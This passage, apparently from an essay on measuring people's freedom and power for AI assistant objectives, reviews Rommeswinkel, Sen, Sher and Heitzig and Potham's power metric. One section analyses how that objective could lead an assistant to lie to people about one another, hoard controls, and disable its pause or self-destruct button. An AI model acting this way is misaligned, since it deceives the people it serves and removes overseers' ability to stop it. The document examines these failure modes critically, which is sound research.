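But if the car breaks down, only one outcome is possible and everyone gets a perfect score of 1. *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* (Bervoets, 2009) reinterprets the same criterion as a measure of predictability and warns that freedom of choice involves more than predictability. The scores also depend on treating who else drives as part of the outcome. If all that counts for Cleo is whether she drives or stays at home, she can guarantee staying at home by not claiming the car, so she also scores 1.

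### Measuring control from behaviour

Rommeswinkel's measure uses the game form and data on how people behave in it, but no utilities. He derives it from six axioms for a policy maker who has to choose between institutions without knowing what anyone wants. In simplified form, an institution's score is

the sum over all people i of [ Vᵢ + dᵢ × I(Sᵢ; Oᵢ) ]

Here Sᵢ is the strategy that person i chooses and Oᵢ is what happens to that person. I(Sᵢ; Oᵢ) is the mutual information between the two, so this part of the score is close to effective empowerment. Vᵢ is the average value that the policy maker, not the person, places on the outcomes. If the policy maker considers all outcomes equally good, only the mutual information matters.

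The weight dᵢ converts person i's control into the policy maker's units, and the theorem allows a different weight for each person. Choosing equal weights therefore means comparing units between people, just as adding up bits does.

Rommeswinkel uses the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s to explain why the measure is based on people's behaviour. By law, no passenger had to give up a seat to another, but drivers regularly made black passengers do so for white ones. Only a handful of women, including Rosa Parks, refused, and the police arrested them. If we list only legal actions, we leave out what the drivers actually did. If we list everything physically possible, we have to include a passenger building her own vehicle. Hardly anyone refused, which shows how little choice passengers had. But like effective empowerment, the measure gives a low score to people who simply always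 want the same thing.

To apply the measure to the car, suppose each person claims it on half of all mornings, independently of the others. Ada drives whenever she claims it, so she has 1 bit. Ben gets it half the time he claims it, so he drives on a quarter of mornings. The uncertainty about whether he will drive is 0.81 bits, and it falls to 0.5 bits on average once we know whether he claimed the car, so he has 0.31 bits. A similar calculation gives Cleo 0.14 bits.

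| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lists | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Max | Driving | Driving | Driving |
| MaxMin | Driving | Staying at home | Staying at home |
| CardMin (lower is better) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rommeswinkel's mutual information | 1 bit | 0.31 bits | 0.14 bits |

The total in the last row is 1.45 bits. If the assistant drew lots whenever several people wanted the car, each person would have 0.38 bits and the total would fall to 1.14 bits, because chance would decide who got the car on some mornings. With equal weights and equally good outcomes, the designers would have to prefer a rule that always puts Ada first over a fair draw.

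Rommeswinkel measures the freedom that goes with a role in an institution rather than the freedom of a particular person. This suits a ward, where many patients use the same bed over time, better than Ada's home, where nobody else takes her place. Rommeswinkel also applies the measure to an economy much like the one that troubled Pattanaik. There, freedom is the extent to which people's preferences, rather than their abilities or economic shocks, determine how much they work and consume.

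### Other people as interference

The original definition of empowerment had a single agent in mind. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend it by treating each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state. Other agents' actions can affect the same state, and they count as interference, like a second conversation on a telephone line. When each agent controls a single quantity, their formula reduces to this, in bits:

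Empowerment = ½ log₂ (1 + signal / (noise + interference))

The signal is how strongly the agent's own actions can change its state. Suppose Ada adjusts the heating in her room, with a signal of 15 and background noise of 1. She has ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits. If Ben keeps opening and closing her door, he adds interference of 4, and she has ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit.

How much other agents interfere with one agent depends on how they act, and their best way of acting depends on the interference they receive. Shah and colleagues let each agent in turn choose the pattern of actions that gives it the most empowerment against the others' current patterns, within a fixed limit on how forcefully it can act. The agents repeat this until their patterns stop changing. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its pattern alone.

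The model assumes that small actions have proportional effects and that actions and noise follow bell curves. This seems reasonable for room temperature but not for a car, which is either there or gone. Each agent also picks its next move as if the others will do nothing at that moment.

Shah and colleagues tested the model only in simulations. In one, an elastic tendon linked the tips of two motorised pendulums, and each motor was programmed to increase its own pendulum's empowerment, meaning control over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and hold the other down. With motors of similar strength, both pendulums could stand upright, though each usually had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum did. When the right-hand motor was programmed to increase the left-hand pendulum's empowerment instead, the left-hand pendulum could stand upright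 even with motors that were otherwise too weak.

Another simulation had a flock of 125 agents that tended to line up with their neighbours. With only this tendency, they settled on a common direction and their average empowerment fell. When each also tried to increase its own empowerment, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions and kept much more empowerment. In a separate test with 100 agents, all the others worked to empower a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose as it moved against the flock, while the rest lined up with one another and gave up their freedom to choose a direction. An assistant can't program Ben and Cleo to empower Ada in this way, but it may control things they depend on, such as the car booking.

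### What the assistant predicts about the others

Every score for one person depends on an assumption about what everyone else will do. Separate lists assume that the others leave everything free. MaxMin assumes that the others do whatever is worst for the person, and Shah and colleagues assume that the others seek as much control as possible for themselves. Rommeswinkel relies on data about what people in each role have done. Heitzig and Potham's power metric also needs a forecast of other people's behavior, since Ada's chance of attaining a goal may depend on what Ben and Cleo do.

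A change in the forecast can change who seems to have the least. Suppose Ada starts working from home and claims the car on only one morning in fifty. On Rommeswinkel's measure, Ben's score rises from 0.31 bits to 0.93 and Cleo's from 0.14 to 0.30, while Ada's falls from 1 to 0.14. An assistant following maximin would now give priority to Ada, although she can still have the car any morning she likes. Ordinary empowerment uses the most informative pattern of claims, which would restore Ada's score to 1 bit, but Ben's and Cleo's scores would still depend on how often the assistant expects Ada to claim the car.

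Cohen's room is harder for measures that rely on forecasts. Since nobody ever leaves, an assistant that learned from past behaviour would predict that any prisoner who tried to leave could do so, and it would give all ten the maximum score. Rommeswinkel's measure would give them all zero, because their choices never vary. If nobody used the open door in Schmidt's other room either, each method would give both rooms the same score. MaxMin distinguishes the rooms, because only the open door guarantees that a prisoner can get out. But MaxMin undervalues telephones, since no subscriber can guarantee getting a line if everyone else might call at once.

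### Adding the scores or measuring the group

Once each score allows for what the others do, adding the scores no longer counts one car three times. If people choose independently, the total can't exceed the information that all their choices together carry about the outcome. For example, if Ada is first in line and everyone claims the car half the time, the separate scores add up to 1.45 bits, while the choices together carry 1.75 bits. The remaining 0.30 bits depend on combinations of choices and aren't included in any individual score.

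Adding up people's separate scores can miss all of the influence they have together. Suppose a staircase light has one switch upstairs and another downstairs, and flipping either changes the light. Ada and Ben each flip their switch half the time, without knowing what the other is doing. Whether the light ends up on is then independent of Ada's choice alone and of Ben's choice alone, so each scores 0 bits. Together, their choices fully determine whether the light is on, so their joint score is 1 bit. An assistant that added up the separate scores would record no loss if it disconnected both switches.

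A joint measure treats the whole household as a single chooser and avoids both mistakes. It gives 1 bit for the light and 2 bits for the car. But it doesn't show who holds the control. The car counts as 2 bits whether Ada has first claim or the assistant draws lots, because the three can bring about any of the four outcomes by agreeing who will claim it. It would still count as 2 bits if Ada kept the only key and decided every morning who could drive. An assistant that maximised the joint measure would then have no reason to get keys cut for Ben and Cleo. It also couldn't apply maximin or the product rule, which need a separate number for each person.

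## Private decisions against unanimous wishes

A joint score leaves out who controls each decision, and some decisions seem to belong to one person. Ada should be able to choose what she reads in bed, even if Ben and Cleo would both choose a different book for her. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even slight protection for such personal choices can conflict with respecting wishes that everyone shares.

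Sen's theorem is about rules that use everyone's preferences to choose among the available outcomes. It keeps two of Arrow's conditions. The rule must work for any preferences people might have, and by the Pareto principle it must never choose an outcome if everyone prefers another available one. The third condition, minimal liberty, is that at least two people can each settle one private matter, such as the colour of their bedroom walls. If one of them prefers pink walls to white, with everything else the same, the rule must never choose white when pink is available.

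No rule meets all three. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this one doesn't need the independence condition.

### One book, two readers

Sen illustrated the theorem with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, retells the example with a prude and a lascivious man. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than have the other man read it. The lascivious man would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

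| | The prude | The lascivious man |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it |
| Second | The prude reads it | The lascivious man reads it |
| Worst | The lascivious man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose a prude and a lascivious man each have the right to decide whether to read a certain book. The prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so his right rules out his reading it. The lascivious man would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so his right rules out nobody reading it. The only remaining option is that the lascivious man reads it, but the Pareto principle rules that out because both men would prefer the prude to read it.

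Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, object that having a single copy of the book makes this a problem of allocation. Somebody has to give it to one man or the other, so the men aren't making separate private choices.

A household version avoids the objection. Ada decides whether to drink wine with dinner, and Ben decides whether to smoke on the balcony. Each gets 1 point for indulging and 2 points if the other abstains. The points only rank each person's preferences, and the example doesn't require comparing Ada's with Ben's.

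| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ada drinks, Ben smokes | 1 | 1 |
| Ada drinks, Ben abstains | 3 | 0 |
| Ada abstains, Ben smokes | 0 | 3 |
| Both abstain | 2 | 2 |

Ada prefers to drink whether or not Ben does, so her right rules out both outcomes in which she abstains. Ben's right likewise rules out both outcomes in which he abstains. That leaves only the first row, in which both drink, although both would prefer the last row, in which both abstain.

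### Letting people waive their rights

Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that a right should lapse when using it would leave its holder worse off. If the prude insists that nobody read the book, the lascivious man can use his own right to read it, which the prude likes less than reading it himself. The prude therefore waives his right and reads the book. By the same reasoning, Ada and Ben both abstain.

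This keeps the Pareto principle, but people's rights now depend on what others want. The agreement is also unstable, because Ada would still rather have the wine once Ben has put away his cigarettes. Somebody has to hold her to it, and if the assistant does, it has to refuse to bring her a drink she asked for.

Alon Harel and Shmuel Nitzan later proposed letting people trade their rights. The prude gains the right to decide whether the lascivious man reads the book, and gives up the right to decide whether he reads it himself. Suzumura objects that letting one man decide what another reads, according to his own tastes, is paternalism. The objection seems weaker if both men really agreed to the trade and can reverse it.

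### Discounting meddlesome wishes

Sen preferred to limit the Pareto principle. In 1976 he suggested that people might not want all of their preferences to count. In this scheme, a liberal wants their preferences to count only when they fit with what others want in their own private matters.

In the book example, the two men's rights together rank the lascivious man reading the book first, nobody reading it second and the prude reading it last. A liberal prude still counts his wish not to read the book, but no longer counts his wish to read it himself rather than let the lascivious man read it. The men then no longer count as unanimous, so the lascivious man reads the book. Sen proved that one liberal is enough to avoid the contradiction, as long as the rights don't already conflict with one another.

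The rule's drawback is that it overrides a wish both men really have. At home, Ada drinks and Ben smokes, although both would be happier if neither did. The rule also requires an assistant to know everyone's preferences so that it can work out which ones a liberal should drop. Suzumura imagines a well-informed umpire doing this.

Another solution, which Suzumura found in 1978, is to let people exercise their rights only within limits set by maximin. Sen had doubted that comparing people's welfare would help much with this kind of paradox. Such comparisons do help here, but someone must judge who is worse off before deciding whether Ada may have her wine.

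Defining freedom as not being in anyone's power, as Schmidt does for Cohen's prisoners, may not avoid the problem. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that the philosopher Philip Pettit's "republican" account of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberty and leads to a version of the same paradox. It also argues that the paradox can't easily be avoided by assuming that people don't have the preferences that cause it.

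### Rights as control over one's own choice

The third reply, which Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 1981, redefines a right as its holder's control over some feature of the outcome, whatever anyone prefers. Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura developed the idea in 1992 using game forms, in which a right specifies what each person may and may not do.

They illustrate it with two men who each own a white shirt and a blue one. The conformist wants to match, preferably in white, and his worst outcome is wearing white while the other man wears blue. The nonconformist wants to differ, and his worst outcome is both men wearing blue. Neither knows what the other wants or will choose. If each avoids his own worst outcome, the conformist wears blue and the nonconformist wears white.

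The conformist would have preferred both to wear white. If his right in Sen's sense covers that comparison, the outcome violates it, although he picked his shirt freely. If each man's right covers his shirt whatever the other wears, every outcome violates somebody's right, because one of the two always wishes he had chosen differently. Gibbard discovered this second paradox, which doesn't involve the Pareto principle. Both problems disappear if the right is simply to choose one's own shirt.

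Game forms also allow for rights that don't depend on what the holder wants. Gaertner and his colleagues imagine a Hindu who hopes the government will execute him for his religion so he can become a martyr. The government would still violate his rights by executing him.

However, control doesn't guarantee an outcome that people like. Ada and Ben can use their rights freely and end up with the wine and the cigarette. *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes* (Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini, 1997) gives conditions under which this conflict with the Pareto principle arises, for several ways of predicting how people will play.

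Game forms also leave out motives. Pattanaik and Xu point out that an employer may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but not for being a Muslim. The action is the same in each case, so a list of permitted actions can't distinguish the acceptable dismissals from the unacceptable one. Nor can a game form distinguish an assistant that stops reserving the car for Ada because Ben needs it from one that stops to punish her for drinking.

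### When everyone wants fewer options

An assistant that only widens options doesn't use people's preferences, so it avoids Sen's contradiction by giving up the Pareto principle for preferences. It may still apply a Pareto principle to option sets, and the two principles can conflict. If Ada, Ben and Cleo all want a lock on the medicine cabinet, the first principle favours the lock, but the second opposes it because it takes an option away from each of them.

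Losing an option never counts as a gain when options are measured by set inclusion, counting, effective freedom or channel capacity. An assistant that used any of these measures to compare what people can do with and without the lock would have no reason to install it, however often the household asked.

Some limits widen people's options by protecting them from one another. Suppose the three share an account with $300 for the week, and whoever shops first can empty it. A limit of $100 each removes Ben's option of spending $300, but it guarantees Cleo $100 even if she shops last. An assistant that considered how the others' actions affect each person's options could approve the limit without knowing that anyone wanted it.

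The lock is harder, because Ada may want it as protection against herself. Heitzig and Potham's power metric can favour the lock, since the metric accounts for mistakes. Suppose Ada can attain 17 goals with the cabinet open and 16 with it locked, and a wrong dose would leave her unable to attain any. With ζ = 2 and no discount, locking the cabinet raises her power if the chance of a wrong dose is above about 3 percent. But the calculation doesn't depend on whether Ada wants the lock, so the assistant would refuse her request for one if the chance were lower than that, and would fit one against her wishes if it were higher.

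### Weighing freedom against what people want

In *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (2015 working paper, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2018), Sher offers a way to count both preferences and protected choices. It starts from a person's effective menu, which is everything they could achieve given how others actually behave. If others use a shared bicycle a third of the time, Ada's menu contains a two-thirds chance of cycling to each place she might want to go.

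The menu has both instrumental and intrinsic value. Its instrumental value is how well Ada can expect to do by choosing from it, averaged over the preferences she might turn out to have. Its intrinsic value comes from access to certain kinds of option, whether or not she will use them. Someone who would never criticise the government gains no instrumental value from being allowed to, but most people would still object if the government took that freedom from her.

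To calculate the intrinsic part, a designer lists the attributes that matter for freedom and gives each a value. When outcomes are certain, the menu's intrinsic value is the sum of the values of all attributes that at least one of its options has. If every outcome is its own attribute with a value of 1, this sum is Pattanaik and Xu's count. A designer can also assign a higher value to opposing the government without punishment than to another television channel.

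For a group, Sher's formula is

the sum over all people i of [ wᵢ × Nᵢ − κ × vᵢ × Lᵢ ]

Nᵢ is the instrumental value of person i's effective menu. Lᵢ is the intrinsic value that person i lacks compared with having complete control. The weight κ sets how much lost freedom matters relative to satisfied preferences, and wᵢ and vᵢ set how much each person counts. Sher derives the formula by assuming that the overall score depends only on the instrumental and intrinsic values of each person's menu and rises with both. The derivation also assumes that a coin toss between two arrangements is worth the average of the two.

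Designers therefore have to judge which attributes matter, how much each is worth and how to set κ. They also have to compare people to choose wᵢ and vᵢ. Sher accepts this, and notes that the coin-toss assumption may conflict with fairness, since a fair draw could seem better than giving either person full control.

In Sher's main example, which also concerns shirts, Ada and Ben each gain 1 point if their own shirt is the colour they prefer and lose 1 if it isn't. Each also gains 1.5 points if the other person's shirt is the colour they prefer for it and loses 1.5 if it isn't. Every combination of colour preferences is equally likely. Losing control of one's own shirt reduces intrinsic value by 1 unit, κ is 0.75 and all other weights are 1.

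| Who controls what | Expected points | Lost control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each controls their own shirt | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each controls the other's shirt | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Each starts with their own and may trade | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Ada and Ben both prefer the second arrangement to the first, but the formula ranks it lower. If κ were below 0.5, the formula would reverse that order. The third arrangement is best because Ada and Ben control each other's shirts by consent, and either could have refused. So trade can remove the conflict here, much as waivers do for the wine and the cigarette.

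Trade doesn't help if only Ben is meddlesome. Suppose he gains or loses 2 points over Ada's shirt, while she gains or loses only 0.5 over his. Letting each control the other's shirt gives 2.5 expected points, compared with 2 if each controls their own. An assistant that considered only satisfied preferences would therefore put Ben in charge of Ada's clothes because he cares more about them than she does. With κ at 0.75, letting each control their own shirt wins again, by 2 to 1. But the formula only penalizes interference, so it would still give Ben control if he cared enough.

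Sher's measure never ranks a smaller menu above a larger one that contains it, so it can't justify someone else imposing the locked cabinet on Ada. But the lock can be counted as one of Ada's own options. Sher applies the measure once, at the start of a period, to everything the person could do during it. Offering Ada a lock then removes none of her options, since she can leave the cabinet open, and later deciding to lock it doesn't lower her score.

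This doesn't settle what should happen when Ada asks for the key at midnight. Sher mentions a smoker who wants to bind his own hands, and says that siding with his wish to quit is a value judgement, even if our knowledge of addiction supports it. He leaves the general problem of people restricting their own future freedom to later research. If any one person can cancel a shared lock, it won't protect that person from a sudden impulse, but if all three must agree to cancel it, Ben alone can keep Ada from her own medicine.

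### Deciding whose choice it is

Adding up options can't protect a private sphere, because the total doesn't show whose life the options concern. Suppose choosing between two shirt colours is worth 1 bit. Ada and Ben have 1 bit each if they choose their own shirts, and also if they choose each other's. If Ben chooses both shirts, he has 2 bits and Ada has none. The sum is 2 bits in all three cases. Maximin rejects the last arrangement, but no rule that uses only these scores can distinguish the first two.

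Rommeswinkel's measure does distinguish them if it counts only what happens to the person making the choice. Ada then scores nothing for choosing Ben's shirt. But somebody has to decide what counts as happening to Ada. What she wears clearly counts, but the music in the living room affects everyone, including her, and Ben's smoke may reach her from the balcony.

A designer therefore needs a list of decisions that belong to particular people, and has to keep the assistant from overriding them to increase the combined total. Giving extra weight to a person's last remaining choice wouldn't be enough, since that choice could be about somebody else's shirt. On a ward, the list might include whether a patient eats, who may see her undressed and whether a visitor may come in. Control of the light in a shared room is harder to assign, because one patient may need it to read while another is trying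 to sleep.

The list also has to cover how people can hand over a decision and take it back. Ada might keep her tablets in her own locked box and give Cleo the key, with instructions to make Ada wait an hour if she asks for the key at night. The assistant could help Ada set this up without deciding that fewer options are good for her, and without locking up anyone else's medicine.

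## An objective that gives most weight to the least powerful

A list of private decisions tells the assistant what to leave alone, but not how to divide its time among Ada, Ben and Cleo. Heitzig and Potham propose a rule for that. It combines each person's power I, measured in bits, into a single number for the whole group:

P = −log₂ of the sum over all people of 2^(−ξ × I)

The parameter ξ (the Greek letter xi) is greater than 0 and sets how much priority people with little power receive.

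The formula is simplest at ξ = 1, the value Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025. Someone who can attain k goals for sure adds 1/k to the sum, so a person with 2 such goals adds 1/2, a person with 16 adds 1/16, and a person with unlimited options would add nothing. The sum measures how powerless people are, and P rises when the sum falls.

### Plan A wins, but only just

Ada, Ben and Cleo have 4, 16 and 4 goals under plan A. At ξ = 1 their terms are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/4, which add up to 0.5625, so P is 0.83 bits. The table gives P for all three plans at four values of ξ, and only the order within each column matters.

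| | ξ = 0.25 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | −0.94 | −0.32 | 0.83 | 9.00 |
| Plan B | −0.93 | −0.41 | 0.39 | 4.96 |
| Plan C | −0.82 | −0.18 | 0.75 | 5.00 |
| Choice | C | C | A | A |

The choice switches from C to A when ξ passes about 0.88.

For small ξ, each person's term is close to 1 − 0.69 × ξ × I. This is linear in I, so a bit counts the same whoever gets it, and the plan with the most bits in total has the highest P. The first column therefore ranks the plans in the same order as the sum of bits (C, B, A). For large ξ, every extra bit shrinks a person's term so much that the worst-off person's term is far larger than the others, as in maximin. The smaller terms still break ties, so the order matches leximin (A, C, B). In the household, ξ = 1 already produces this order.

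Plan A's lead over plan C is small at ξ = 1, but giving Cleo more goals under plan C would never eliminate it. Plan C leaves Ada with 2 goals and Ben with 16, and their two terms alone add up to 0.5625, the total for everyone under plan A. Even if plan C gave Cleo a million goals, her term would be slightly above zero, so plan A would still win.

### The axioms and what each one does

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of axioms:

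1. Individualism. P depends only on how much power each person has.
2. Anonymity. Swapping Ada's number with Ben's changes nothing.
3. Monotonicity. P rises whenever anyone's power rises, without sudden jumps.
4. Independence. If Ben has the same power in two situations, the amount he has doesn't affect which situation ranks higher.
5. Disempowerment focus. Adding an all-powerful person to the group leaves P unchanged.
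6. Delay invariance. If all goals become harder to attain by the same factor for everyone, for example through a common delay, the ranking of situations stays the same.
7. Inequality aversion. Moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as they don't change places.
8. Limited trade-off. Some losses are so serious that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them.
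9. Additivity. If there is only one person, P adds up across independent parts of life.

The first four imply that P transforms each person's power, adds the results and then transforms the total. The disempowerment focus makes the first transformation the same for groups of any size. It also requires each person's contribution to level off as their power grows, because otherwise an all-powerful person would change the result.

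Delay invariance then limits the curve to three types. A common delay subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, and only these types always keep the ranking intact when that happens. The first grows exponentially, and adding up everyone's goals is an example. The second is a straight line, which gives the sum of bits. The third levels off and gives the formula for P. The disempowerment focus has already excluded the first two, since neither levels off. Heitzig and Potham select the third using either inequality aversion or limited trade-off, so these two axioms, which look most like moral commitments, are redundant. Additivity only fixes the outer logarithm, which doesn't affect how plans rank at a given moment.

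Anyone who objects to giving the least powerful so much priority should therefore examine the disempowerment focus. It limits how much any gain can be worth, though it sounds harmless because it seems odd that a person who can do anything should affect how we judge everyone else's situation. With 16 goals, Ben has a term of 1/16, so no gain of his can reduce the total by more than that. Heitzig and Potham want this limit because their main worry is people losing power. They concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme, especially regarding inequality.

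Delay invariance can also be disputed. Subtracting the same number of bits from everyone divides everyone's goals by the same factor, so the ranking can depend only on the ratios between people. If everyone in the household had a thousand times as many goals, the assistant would still put Ada's 2,000 ahead of Cleo's 4,000. A designer might well think that the priority given to the least powerful should fade once everyone has plenty, as it does under a threshold rule. The axiom excludes such rules, although its justification concerns discounting, not fairness.

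The independence axiom rules out weights based on rank. Whether Ada is worst-off or second worst-off can depend on how well off Ben is, even if neither plan affects him, and the axiom doesn't allow the decision between plans to depend on that information. This seems reasonable when Ben has nothing to do with the choice, but someone who cares about equality across the whole household would probably reject the axiom.

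Individualism leaves out power that people have only together, such as Ada and Ben's joint control of the staircase light. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative in which every group also has a score for attaining its collective goals, and P depends on all these scores. They don't develop this alternative, which would need seven scores even for a household of three, counting each person alone as a group.

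Anonymity again means that one bit for Ada counts as much as one bit for Ben when they have the same power. P compares both levels and units, so it depends on more comparisons than either the sum rule or maximin.

Measuring transfers in bits makes the inequality aversion stronger than it looks. Moving one bit from Ben to Ada counts as an improvement, even though he drops from 16 goals to 8 and she rises only from 2 to 4. Trades are less lopsided among people with many options. At ξ = 1, taking one option from someone with 20 is an improvement only if another person with 20 gains at least two, or someone with 40 gains at least five.

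### Protecting a person's last choice

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last binary choice, when she has only two certain options left. Suppose Ada and Cleo have 2 goals each, so their terms add up to 1. If Ada loses one of hers, her term alone is 1, and no gain for Cleo can bring the total back down to 1. Heitzig and Potham relate this to minimal individual rights, though the formula treats Ada's last choice the same way whether it concerns her own life or somebody else's.

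Two people's combined gains can outweigh a third person's loss of her last choice. If Ada, Ben and Cleo have 2 goals each, the reciprocals add up to 1.5. Cutting Ada to 1 goal and raising the others to 5 each lowers the total to 1.4, so the assistant would do it. One person's gain can't outweigh Ada's loss if that person starts with at least 2 goals. But if Cleo starts with only 1, raising her to 3 is enough to justify cutting Ada from 2 goals to 1.

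For larger groups, Heitzig and Potham prove that the last choice is safe against k other people who start with 1 bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. On a ward of 30 patients, protecting each patient against the 29 others requires ξ to be at least log₂ 30, or about 4.9.

Setting ξ as high as 4.9 brings back Arrow's objection to maximin. Suppose the robot must again choose between the call button, worth 0.1 bits to a patient with one goal, and doubling the other 29 patients' options, this time from 8 goals to 16. At ξ = 4.9, each extra bit divides a person's term by about 30, so people with 8 goals hardly count. The call button reduces the sum by 0.29, while doubling the other patients' options reduces it by only 0.001. The robot would help the 29 only if ξ were below about 2.4, but at that level each patient's last choice would be safe against only four others.

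No value of ξ avoids both problems on this ward. A separate rule against removing anyone's last choice would probably work better than raising ξ to protect that choice, because the designers could then choose ξ based on how much ordinary gains and losses should count.

### Adding up over time and uncertainty

P describes one moment, but the assistant also has to consider later ones, and it can't be certain what will happen. Heitzig and Potham combine everything in a long-term measure:

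L = −log₂ of the expected value of [ the sum over future steps t of γᵗ × 2^(−η × P) ]^ρ

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later steps. A larger η (eta) makes the assistant more reluctant to accept a bad period in exchange for a good one, and a larger ρ (rho) makes it more reluctant to gamble. The axioms for uncertainty also allow risk-neutral and risk-seeking versions, so the caution is a choice rather than a consequence of the axioms.

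Because the formula combines people first and moments second, it can fail to reward taking turns. Suppose one person in the household has 4 goals each day and the other two have 2, and all the goals concern that day only. P is the same every day whether the person with 4 is always Ada or changes from day to day, so L is the same too. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe the opposite order, calculating each person's power over a lifetime before combining people. The assistant would then favour taking turns if ξ is above 1. They prefer to combine people first mainly for practical reasons. Doing so gives a measure of present power that can serve as a reward during training, or as a limit on an assistant that otherwise works for its current user.

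The assistant chooses among actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, and a parameter β controls how much more likely they are. If it considers only the present, with η and ρ at 1 and β at 5, it would choose plan A about 51 percent of the time, plan C 39 percent and plan B 11 percent. Heitzig and Potham want this randomness because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and pursuing it too single-mindedly could make those aspects much worse. But when two plans score almost equally, who gets help may depend largely on chance.

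### Dividing an hour between two patients

Heitzig and Potham predict that the assistant will usually divide a resource equally between two people in the same position if each additional unit adds no more power than the one before. They suggest that money might work this way if each payment buys one more independent choice that somebody else makes in the person's favour.

The prediction can fail if small amounts do little good. Suppose a full hour of physiotherapy gives a patient 1 bit, but half an hour gives only a quarter of a bit. At ξ = 1, the robot would spend the whole hour on one patient. It would split the hour only if ξ were above about 3.5. In another of the paper's examples, where the first small amount matters a great deal, one person gets about 14 percent and the other gets the rest.

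Both patients in these examples benefit equally from the same time. On a real ward, one might need twice as long to gain as much, and equal time would then leave them with unequal power. The objective takes this into account, but how it divides the time depends on ξ. A low value favours the patient who gains faster, and a high value gives more time to the one who gains more slowly.

### Lying, hoarding and refusing to switch off

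The objective can reward an assistant for misleading people about one another. Heitzig and Potham give a two-person example, which we can set in a small kitchen. Ada and Ben both want to cook, and each can either insist on having the space or be accommodating. If both are accommodating, each succeeds three times in four. If only one insists, that person always succeeds and the other succeeds a third of the time. If both insist, each succeeds one time in six.

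Each person does best to accommodate if they expect the other to insist, and to insist if they expect the other to accommodate. With correct expectations, one therefore insists and the other accommodates. But if the assistant tells each of them that the other will insist, both accommodate and both do fairly well. With ξ = 1 and ζ = 2, this raises P from −3.3 bits to −1.8. The lie mainly helps the person who would have accommodated without it, since the objective gives that person the most weight.

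Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such behaviour is undesirable, because it happens only when it increases people's combined power. That seems too lenient for a home or a ward, where people need to believe what the assistant tells them about one another. As a remedy, they suggest penalising the assistant for any gap between what people expect others to do and what the assistant expects them to do. The penalty would have to outweigh gains like the one in the kitchen.

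The assistant may also gain power without aiming for it. In another example, a robot opens boxes of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because handing over switches people can't use would delay opening the next box. P measures only people's power, so it doesn't reflect that the robot has gained more than they have.

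A robot that believes it is very useful has a reason to stay switched on. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who has 100 bits of power with the robot running and 90 without it. The robot leaves its pause button working only if the person has less than about a 1 in 11 chance of pressing it at each step. It also disables a self-destruct button unless the person is very unlikely to press it. These calculations involve one person. On a ward, pausing the robot for one patient would also deprive the others of its help, which would presumably give it more reason to refuse.

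The formula also assumes a fixed group of people, and Heitzig and Potham expect disputes in large settings about who belongs to it. A patient with a single goal adds 1 to the sum. If the software removed her from the list when she died, the sum would fall and P would rise. The designers would therefore have to keep in the calculation everyone whose death or departure the robot could influence.

### A test with one person

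In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a simulation on a small grid. A simulated person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door that they couldn't open. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted, and it counted every open square as a possible goal. It learned by trial and error, with ξ = 1 and no reward for reaching any particular square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

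Stepping aside is encouraging because nobody programmed the robot to do it. But the experiment involved only one person, so P is ξ times that person's power, and every value of ξ ranks situations in the same order. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the robot divides its help well among several people. The 2026 paper contains no experiment and leaves testing to a companion paper.

No published test of P with several people has turned up. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, again study a robot with a single human and leave larger groups for later. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports the closest experiment, a simulation of an assistant that maximises the sum of two people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant working only for its user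 had reduced a bystander's empowerment, the joint assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all the layouts, the bystander collected more reward and the user less. Including a second person therefore changes what an assistant does. But the experiment provides little evidence about giving priority to the least powerful, because a plain sum corresponds to ξ near zero and the experiment measured empowerment instead of power over goals.

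### Whether a scale from 0 to 1 solves the problem

Heitzig and Potham argue that measuring goal attainment on a scale from 0 to 1 avoids "typical utility aggregation problems", such as utility monsters and the fact that many utility functions can fit the same person.

The argument works for a single goal. Ada's chance of reaching the bathroom has a fixed zero and a fixed maximum, so nobody can rescale it the way they can rescale Ben's numbers for tea and coffee. But her power depends on a list of goals, and the list has no natural length. If the software splits each of Ada's options into sixteen, as it did with the radio stations, she gains 4 bits under every plan. At ξ = 1, P becomes 1.61 for plan A, 1.75 for plan B and 3.00 for plan C. The assistant then switches from plan A, which now ranks last, to plan C.

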